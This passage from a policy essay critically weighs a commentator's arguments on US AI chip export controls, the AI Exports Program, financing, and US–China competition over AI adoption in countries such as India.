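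He also makes the caps sound looser for American companies than they were by mentioning the 25 percent limit only for foreign ones. But he overstates the harm when he writes that France would be constrained in serving fellow EU members. Although a French company could put only 7 percent of its chips in Poland, Polish customers could use its data centers in France over the internet.

Kennedy's complaint that the quota treated India and Tuvalu alike is fair of the basic quota. But Tuvalu would never need 50,000 advanced chips, and India could have hosted several trusted companies with far more if it had reached an agreement with Washington. The quotas would have mattered mainly to a few large or wealthy countries, such as India, Israel and the Gulf states. Kennedy is right that these countries are important, but he exaggerates when he warns that American companies would be "unfettered" in only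 18 countries while China had the whole world. American companies could still have sold chips in the middle tier, where many countries would never have reached the limit.

The rest of his case is a chain with three steps:

1. Countries that cannot get enough American computing power, or that resent the limits, turn to Chinese suppliers.
2. American companies lose sales and have less to spend on research, while their Chinese competitors have more.
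3. China gains data from the countries it supplies and leverage over them.

The first step in Kennedy's argument requires China to have enough computing power to sell. In January 2025 it had plenty of phone networks, cloud services and open-weight models to offer, but few advanced chips. A country that had used up its American quota could not simply have ordered another 50,000 comparable chips from Huawei. Kennedy's best reply is that buyers commit to suppliers for many years, and that Huawei would eventually catch up. The argument then depends on a forecast of Huawei's production, which he does not provide.

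The second step is weaker for chips than for other products. Sobolik, of the Hudson Institute, argues that export controls do not seem to be materially harming Nvidia, citing a February 2026 boast by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about demand for computing. When buyers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, it can sell the chips that one country cannot buy to another. This would change if demand fell. Makers of chip-manufacturing equipment are more exposed than Nvidia, and Kennedy quotes a report that their revenue was already falling as they left China.

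The Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* also argues against broad controls on sales to China. Kennedy's argument is easier to defend because it mostly concerns sales to India or Poland, which earn the same money with less risk of helping the Chinese military. The third step of his argument depends on the first, since China gains data and leverage only where its companies win the business.

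### What he would keep, drop and add

Kennedy would keep the licensing requirements, the conditions on trusted data centers and the controls on model weights. He would remove the quotas and placement limits, "perhaps replacing them with reporting requirements" to guide licensing decisions. He would also give middle-tier countries a way to join the top tier. Under the rule, security assurances could double a country's quota but not change its tier.

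The path to the top tier is his best proposal, because it would give governments such as India's a reason to tighten their own controls. He added detail in December 2025 in *America AI Exports Program Comments* (Kennedy, 2025), proposing that trusted partners qualify for faster licenses through cybersecurity, honest procurement, protection of intellectual property and cooperation on export controls.

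The reporting requirement is less convincing. Trusted data centers already had to report their chips twice a year, so it would add little for them. It would also do little against smuggling, since a smuggler can lie on a form. The quotas had a clear advantage here because they limited how many chips could be smuggled through any one country. Kennedy complains that quotas would create a "chaotic approval process", but licenses without quotas leave companies less sure how many chips officials will approve.

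In *360° View*, Kennedy, Haar and colleagues (2026) each gave advice on spreading American AI while denying it to adversaries' militaries. Kennedy asked for export controls alongside more energy and access to foreign markets. Jerry Haar went further, saying that licenses for risky countries should require monitoring at the data center, tamper-resistant reporting by the equipment, and rapid shutdown after a violation. These measures would replace the quotas' protection against smuggling better than paperwork would. Congress has considered a related idea in the Chip Security Act, which Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes as an attempt to stop the illegal diversion of chips to China.

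### What happened to the rule

In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, would formally rescind it and would write a replacement. The decision dropped the caps, as Kennedy wanted, but also the parts of the rule he wanted to keep, including the worldwide license requirement and the controls on model weights. Because the caps never applied, nobody can observe whether they would have driven countries to China.

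The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw risks in every option. Tight controls would cut American companies off from large markets, as Kennedy feared. Removing most controls outside China would allow large-scale smuggling to continue and move a strategic industry to countries with different interests. Separate deals with each government would require thousands of licensing decisions that officials lacked the capacity to make. Kennedy's plan avoids the loss of markets but could still overload officials, since it relies on licenses and on negotiating each country's promotion.

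In January 2026 BIS reopened the Chinese market by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best, and President Trump added a 25 percent tariff that works as a fee on exports to China, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that this sent "mixed signals", because Congress was considering limits on China's cloud access in the same month. The sales go well beyond what Kennedy argued for in January 2025, which was freer trade with undecided countries and a block on computing power for authoritarian militaries.

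IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that sales at the limit of 890,000 chips would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 level. It also concluded that nobody could reliably keep the chips from military users. Actual sales have been much smaller. In July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "very few shipments", according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026). CSIS's *Export Controls* attributes the low expectations for sales to restrictions by both governments.

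Kennedy claims that the controls pushed China toward domestic chips, but China also has restrictions of its own. If Beijing limits purchases even when Washington permits them, it wants independence for its own reasons, and selling it more chips is unlikely to change that. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* notes that Chinese leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness over a decade ago, and argues that Beijing wants both American chips and a domestic industry. Kennedy seems to accept part of this, since the Michael Dukakis Institute's summary of his interview calls the move to domestic chips "planned". The controls may have sped up a move that China had already decided to make.

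The government has also returned to the cloud gap that Kennedy described in 2024. The American Action Forum reports that export controls have expanded to cover remote cloud services, which can let foreign customers use advanced chips without importing them. Kennedy had called limits on such services "sound steps" even while attacking the quotas. Enforcing these limits will depend on whether data centers can identify customers who hide behind companies registered elsewhere.

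Controls on models have also returned in another form. The American Action Forum says the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026.

### Whether controls on China work

Kennedy wrote his January 2025 article four days after DeepSeek released R1, a model that he said rivaled OpenAI's o1 while being more efficient and free to download. He took it as proof that Washington was wrong to treat American computing power as irreplaceable. R1 does show that good engineering can make up for some missing hardware. But DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 controls and the US banned from sale to China a year later. So R1 is better evidence of what a Chinese company could do with fairly good American chips than of what it could do without them. American companies can also copy efficient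 methods that DeepSeek publishes and run them on more chips.

Chinese developers have described chips as a serious constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving existing customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. Companies that want the controls lifted have a reason to complain about them, but Liang's remark complicates the argument that DeepSeek shows the controls failed.

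Assessments of China's hardware support the same conclusion. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former technology official at the National Security Council, rejected the claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that China is only "nanoseconds behind" the US in chipmaking. He argued that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls are working. The H200 estimate by IAPS also implies a severe shortage, since 890,000 chips, none of them Nvidia's best, would have more than tripled China's expected processing power in 2026.

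Huawei has still made progress, though not entirely on its own. In *Ten Steps*, Kennedy noted the "mysterious appearance" of technology from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, in Huawei's recent chips, and took it as a sign that the controls are hard to enforce. The TSMC technology also makes those chips weaker evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency than they first appear.

Limited evidence supports the view that the controls encourage Chinese innovation. Liu, Liu and colleagues, economists at Fudan University, MIT and Harvard, found that suppliers of controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications related to restricted products. This supports Kennedy's claim that the controls accelerated China's efforts, but it does not show how close those efforts have come to replacing Nvidia's chips, because a company can apply for a patent long before it can mass-produce a competitive product.

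Lawfare published a stronger version of the argument in 2026. After three years of tighter controls, the gap in AI between the United States and China had narrowed. Chinese open-weight models had also risen from less than 2 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, to roughly 61 percent among the top models. The conclusion was that denying China chips may have forced it to build the cheap, open technology that is now spreading. That could be true, but the gap might have narrowed more without the controls. OpenRouter's traffic also covers only part of the market and excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

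Specialists draw opposite lessons from these facts. David Feith, who worked on China policy in both Trump administrations, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that smuggling and loopholes appeared to have let "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology reach China, and he urged Congress to strengthen both the rules and their enforcement (Feith, 2026). If he is right, China's progress is partly due to gaps in the controls and their enforcement, and tighter controls could achieve more. CSIS says Washington should reject any further expansion of the controls. It says they have led China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency, and that Washington has also used them to raise revenue and bargain over trade. Chatham House takes a position close to Kennedy's, concluding that controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI.

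On balance, the evidence suggests that the controls have limited China's computing power more than the quality of its best models. Kennedy was therefore too dismissive in the Goldman Sachs interview. A shortage of chips makes it harder for Chinese companies to run data centers for customers abroad, which is the business he fears they will win. It does much less to stop the spread of open-weight models, because foreign users can run them on their own machines, including ones with American chips.

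## His case that the winner will be whoever's AI systems the world adopts

Kennedy expects most countries to buy AI much as they buy a phone network, as a working system that someone else finances, installs and maintains. A health ministry that wants AI in its clinics needs steady electricity, a data center, software in local languages and staff who can run it, none of which a slightly better model provides. In *America Just Entered the AI Systems Race*, Kennedy concluded that the US could build the world's most advanced AI and still lose, because the winner will be "the country whose systems the world adopts".

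### From the best models to the most installations

He came to this view gradually. In his April 2025 speech, *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, Kennedy called the race "ours to lose", partly because most digital content and scientific research is in English, which he thought gave American models a structural advantage. Chinese developers can train on the same English text, so the advantage was never secure. The speech already contained much of his later program. He wanted to let more countries earn access to American technology, to invest jointly in cloud services and training in developing regions, and to offer a trusted open model to compete with DeepSeek, which he suggested building on Meta's Llama. The *AI Strategy* page on his website shows how far he has moved since. It leaves models off its list of the six layers that a country must align to deploy AI: compute, energy, capital, connectivity,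 governance and alliances.

Kennedy expects the contest to be decided by the "global middle", the countries in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America that have not settled on American or Chinese systems. In *America's AI Problem Isn't Technology—It's Thinking Too Transactionally*, Kennedy (2026) argues that these countries are still building their infrastructure and will supply the next wave of users and data. Whoever equips them first sets the technical standards and the rules for data. Local companies then build on the supplier's systems, which become expensive to replace, and the supplier keeps its influence for decades.

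Kennedy probably overstates the size of this prize. In an earlier essay, *Outrunning the Dragon Means Running Together*, Kennedy (2025) put 85 percent of the world's population outside the American alliance. That is about right, but it includes China, which has 17 percent of the world's people and is not going to adopt American AI, so at most 68 percent is left to compete for. Population is also a poor measure of a market, since the US and its allies produce over half of the world's economic output.

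The link between adoption and influence is less certain than he suggests. Most of the world's smartphones run American operating systems, yet the European Union wrote the data protection law that many other countries copied, and American companies had to comply with it. Governments can also try to influence the rules directly. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe a campaign by Chinese diplomats on AI governance, including at a United Nations meeting in May. Selling systems probably helps a country shape standards, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

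### How far his examples carry over to AI

Kennedy's most frequent example is 5G. The US helped write the standards for these networks, but Chinese companies offered equipment, construction and loans together, and won much of the market in developing countries. He concludes that "standards matter — but infrastructure wins". The comparison works well for data centers and cloud services, because moving a government's records off them is costly, but badly for models, because a developer can often switch between them by changing a few lines of code. The US also starts from a stronger position in AI, where it has leading companies in chips, clouds and models, than in 5G, where it had no large maker of radio equipment to back.

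China's power over rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, comes from being hard to replace as a producer and has little to do with which country's technology others adopt. The US let processing move abroad and later found that China controlled the supply. If anything, this example supports those who want the US to guard its own control over the supply of advanced chips.

In *Summit Mismatch*, his essay on the Trump–Xi summit, Kennedy warned that American AI still depends on China for mineral processing, batteries and industrial components, while China has spent years reducing its dependence on the US. He complained that Washington negotiates one deal at a time while Beijing plans whole systems. He repeated the complaint in August in *Critical Minerals Need a Full Operating System* (Kennedy, 2026), writing that the US still treats mineral security as a series of separate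 transactions. The contrast makes China's planning look somewhat better than it is, since its overseas lending has also left unpaid debts and stalled projects.

His Kodak example works against him. Kennedy, who interned there in 1982, credits the company's early success to a system of film, processing and distribution that grew stronger with every customer. He blames its decline on managers who kept improving products within that system instead of changing it. But Kodak had what he wants for the US, a system that customers around the world had adopted, and digital photography made it obsolete. A large enough advance in AI could do the same to the systems countries install now.

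Kennedy's most original example is about supermarkets. In *Building an AI Stack the World Wants to Choose*, Kennedy (2025) recalls that American food companies, including his former employer Pillsbury, earned less in Britain than at home because four grocery chains controlled access to shoppers. He fears that a cloud company, chipmaker or model developer could gain similar power over an American AI stack. The parallel fits cloud companies well, because they sell other developers' models alongside their own, much as supermarkets stock their own brands next to rival ones. But powerful supermarkets can also lower prices, so a foreign government might mind such a gatekeeper less than American suppliers would.

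### His design for American AI exports

In December 2025 Kennedy turned these ideas into advice for the American AI Exports Program, in answer to the Commerce Department's questions about the consortia, or groups of companies, that it would support. Kennedy recommended:

- *Replaceable layers*: each consortium should explain how a customer could replace its chips, cloud service, network security or model controls without being locked in.
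- *Local control*: host governments should set requirements for data, audits and critical infrastructure, but leave the choice of companies to the consortium.
- *Entry by standard*: allied and local companies should be able to join if they meet requirements on cybersecurity, auditing and export controls, whatever their nationality.
- *Energy and telecom*: the stack should cover reliable power, fiber networks and undersea cables as well as computing.
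- *Fast financing*: agencies should offer a menu of standard tools instead of designing each deal from scratch.
- *Installations*: the government should judge the program by how many systems it gets up and running abroad.

Any type of company could lead a consortium, provided it could manage the project and answer for its security. He also favored selecting several consortia, so that no single group became a gatekeeper. Trusted partner countries would get priority for financing as well as faster export licenses.

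He offered less advice on the hard choices, answering "Pass" when Commerce asked what difficulties a consortium might face in assembling a full stack and when it asked about trade-offs between regions. He suggested starting with security partners, supply-chain hubs and countries with plenty of energy. Those are sensible places to build data centers, but many are wealthy, and the poorer countries central to his argument would have to wait.

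Kennedy wants other countries to adopt American systems because systems are hard to remove, but he also wants these systems designed so that customers can remove any part. These aims conflict, because a country that can easily replace an American model with another American model can probably replace it with Qwen too. Kennedy answers that governments will not buy systems they fear losing control of, and that avoiding lock-in is itself a security benefit. That is a good reason to offer replaceable parts, but the US would then have to keep winning its customers over and could not count on decades of influence from a single sale.

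### The program so far, and the gaps he sees

President Trump ordered the program in July 2025, and Commerce published its call for proposals in April 2026. Kennedy says it asks consortia to combine hardware, data pipelines, models, cybersecurity and applications. He welcomed it as a "long-overdue correction" because it treats the whole stack as the product. In summarizing the call, he mentions neither power nor telecom, the two parts he had most wanted Commerce to specify.

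He then named three gaps, the first of which is money. The program offers consortia access to government financing, but many of the countries he has in mind must choose between AI and basic needs such as a larger power grid, while Chinese sellers include loans, construction and long-term service in their offers.

The second gap concerns what Kennedy calls the volume market, the many customers who need an affordable product more than the best one. In *From Architecture to Execution*, Kennedy and Kucik (2026) expect mid-tier and open-weight models to determine who wins this market, because they cost less and can work in local languages and over slow connections. This is one of Kennedy's strongest points, but frontier models may matter just as much, since companies often turn their best model into a cheap one a year later.

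The third gap is local participation. Kennedy wants a partner country's cloud, telecom and software companies to join the consortium, which would give them a stake in its success. He and Kucik found in March that US officials were open to this but had not said which companies could join, under what standards or through what legal arrangements.

The program had received 78 applications, according to reports in July. This shows that companies are interested, but it is weak evidence of success by Kennedy's measure, because an application may never lead to an installation.

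Since then, Kennedy has focused mostly on financing. Kennedy and Kucik (2026), in *Building the Institutions of Strategic Capital*, drew on a private roundtable to explain how public money could attract much larger private sums. A government can promise to cover part of a lender's losses. A bank has no reason to check whether a project makes sense if the government guarantees the whole loan, but American banks may find the deal unprofitable if the guarantee is 80 percent or less. On a $100 million loan, an 80 percent guarantee leaves $20 million at risk, and the bank has to hold capital against it. The brief also describes agencies with separate mandates, and rules against double-dipping that can stop two of them from investing in the same project. *Financing Complete Systems*, another roundtable brief from NYU DRI, the institute that houses WISC, finds a similar gap between strong individual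 American products and projects that customers can fully finance and operate.

Two political problems make the financing harder. In December 2025 Kennedy listed USAID among the agencies that should fund AI infrastructure, but the State Department had taken over what remained of the agency that July. The exports program also rests on an executive order, and he and Kucik warn that investors in projects lasting decades cannot rely on such orders because the next president can reverse them.

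### Selling to countries that already use Chinese equipment

Many of the countries Kennedy hopes to win over already have Huawei equipment in their phone networks. If the US refuses to sell them AI until they remove the equipment, he expects them to buy from China instead. He calls these countries "mixed-trust" environments and wants American companies to sell there with safeguards in the system's design, governance and applications.

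He does not list the safeguards, but one standard safeguard is encryption. It can protect data passing between a ministry and an American data center, but the network operator could still collect metadata, slow the connection or cut it off. A tax office could accept those risks more easily than an air defense command could.

Kennedy's position here is more practical than his warnings about Huawei elsewhere, and it weakens them. If American AI can run safely over a partly Chinese network, Huawei's presence in a country is a problem to manage and does not mean China has won there.

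### An alliance on data and AI standards

Kennedy also thinks democracies are wasting effort on disputes with one another. In August 2025 he proposed a "Digital Steel Accord", a narrow agreement on data and AI standards that would begin with the US and the European Union and later extend to partners such as Japan and Singapore. The name recalls the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, which later grew into the European Union.

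The accord would aim for interoperability, meaning that systems approved in one country would work in another even if the two countries' laws differed. This is easier to achieve than a single set of rules, and it would spare companies duplicate approvals. But the 1951 community had an authority that could bind its members, and Kennedy does not say who would settle disputes under his accord. He also asks Europe to make most of the compromises. He blames the EU's AI Act for contributing to an "exodus" of talent, although European researchers were moving to American companies long before the act took effect in 2024.

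Europeans' doubts about the US are now a larger obstacle than their regulations. Kennedy (2026) spent five days in meetings in London, Brussels and Paris, and reported in *Recalibration* that some senior officials regard the US and China as equivalent pressures on their independence. He replies that an ally one disagrees with is different from an authoritarian rival. He is right that the governments differ, but that does not answer the European fear that Washington might cut off access. Kennedy seems to recognize this, since he says the US must show "consistent partnership". He warns that if Europe built a separate digital sphere, no amount of investment in developing countries would repair the damage.

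### What India shows

Kennedy calls India the most important test of his argument. After a border crisis with China in 2020, India kept Huawei out of its 5G networks by requiring trusted vendors, and Samsung, Ericsson and Nokia expanded there. In *The AI Systems Race Runs Through India*, Kennedy (2026) adds that India offered data centers a tax holiday until about 2047 and opened nuclear power to private investors. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle committed tens of billions of dollars, and OpenAI introduced cheaper plans. Indian companies such as Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services fit the foreign technology into local businesses and government offices.

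This is good evidence that American companies can win a large market while leaving the customer in control. It is weaker evidence for the exports program, because the companies made these commitments before Commerce called for proposals, and India attracted them with its size and its own policies. A poorer country with an unreliable grid may need public financing, which India did not, but few such countries have India's software industry or its reasons to distrust China.

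India also complicates the idea of a contest between two powers. Kennedy praises it for avoiding exclusive alliances. In an India Today interview, *India proves that AI domination will not be a US versus China*, the strategist Parag Khanna argued that India's low-cost public digital systems appeal to countries wary of both American corporations and Chinese state control. Kennedy said in April 2025 that no "third digital pole" could match the two powers in scale. That is still true of chips and frontier models, but a country doesn't need to match them in either to offer others a payment or identity system.

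### Who is ahead in adoption

Whether the US or China is ahead in adoption depends on what is counted. The US is far ahead in cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had over 60 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, and Alibaba had about 4 percent, according to Synergy Research Group. China leads in open-weight models, though the size of its lead varies by measure. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, found that Chinese developers had about 17 percent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, against just under 16 percent for American ones. Chinese developers' lead on OpenRouter in 2026 was much larger.

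Microsoft, which competes with the Chinese companies, estimated in January 2026 that use of DeepSeek was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Outside China, DeepSeek's largest market shares were in countries such as Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where American companies do little business. Winston Ma, writing with Kennedy and colleagues, sees many "swing states" combining American and Chinese systems and a larger number of poorer countries moving toward China. The African figures fit that description, but the cloud figures suggest that the move has not yet brought Chinese companies much revenue.

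Kennedy counts installations, which would not settle who is winning either, because the count would include a half-empty data center but not a million downloads of Qwen. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center on India's AI summit gives three possible meanings of "diffusion": the number of people with access to AI tools, the number of local entrepreneurs building on them, or the share of the economy that uses them. The essay also notes that one country's success in spreading AI need not reduce another's. If a Kenyan company uses Qwen for translation and an American cloud for storage, it is hard to say which country has won.

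### If the frontier matters more than he thinks

AI's growing role in AI research is the most serious challenge to Kennedy's argument. Developers already use their models to write code and run experiments. If better models make that research faster, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. The leader could then sell better and cheaper systems, and its military and intelligence agencies would benefit even if no other country bought them. Jake Sullivan considers the American lead at the frontier "material", according to The Harvard Crimson.

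Kennedy calls frontier leadership "the starting point", but in these essays he does not consider that a lead at the frontier might compound. His view is strongest if rivals can keep copying advances within months, as Chinese developers have done so far. China's emphasis on wide use may also be partly a response to its limits. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' pursuit of other kinds of progress to both constraints on the industry and government policy.

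China's offer to the volume market may change too. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China's most powerful models will not remain free to download. Foreign customers would then have to use those models as a service, which would give Chinese companies more of the data and leverage that Kennedy worries about. But serving those customers would take more chips than the companies have. American companies would have an opening, provided they had affordable open models to offer.

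### Independence from both powers, and the risk of diversion

Kennedy would give countries that want independence a large role, with data centers under local rules, local companies in the consortium, and the right to audit. These measures would reduce dependence but not end it. An American company that runs a data center in Brazil must still obey American law, including a 2018 act under which US authorities can demand data that it stores abroad. The authorities need a warrant or other legal process, which is a difference from China, but a foreign government may still object. Washington can also change what it allows companies to sell, as it did in 2026 when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Kennedy asks for "clear and predictable policy signals", but a consortium cannot promise those on the government's behalf.

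Government backing could make the problem worse. In the April 2025 speech, Kennedy wanted the world to understand that American companies "are not arms of the state". Selling their products through a federal program, with federal loans and help from diplomats, makes that harder to believe. He tries to limit the effect by having industry lead the consortia and confining the government to setting rules and reducing risk.

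Wider exports also create more opportunities for *diversion*, in which a buyer passes chips, or access to them, to someone the US wants to exclude. Kennedy told Commerce that the risk of diversion and the strength of a partner's legal system should determine what the US provides, and he asked for secure computing and procedures that outsiders can audit. He gave the subject only a few lines. The danger depends a good deal on who runs the equipment, because an American operator can watch for missing chips and suspicious customers, while chips sold outright can disappear. Kennedy wants local companies to help operate the systems, which would make the systems more acceptable abroad but harder to supervise. He has not said which parts of a data center those companies should control.
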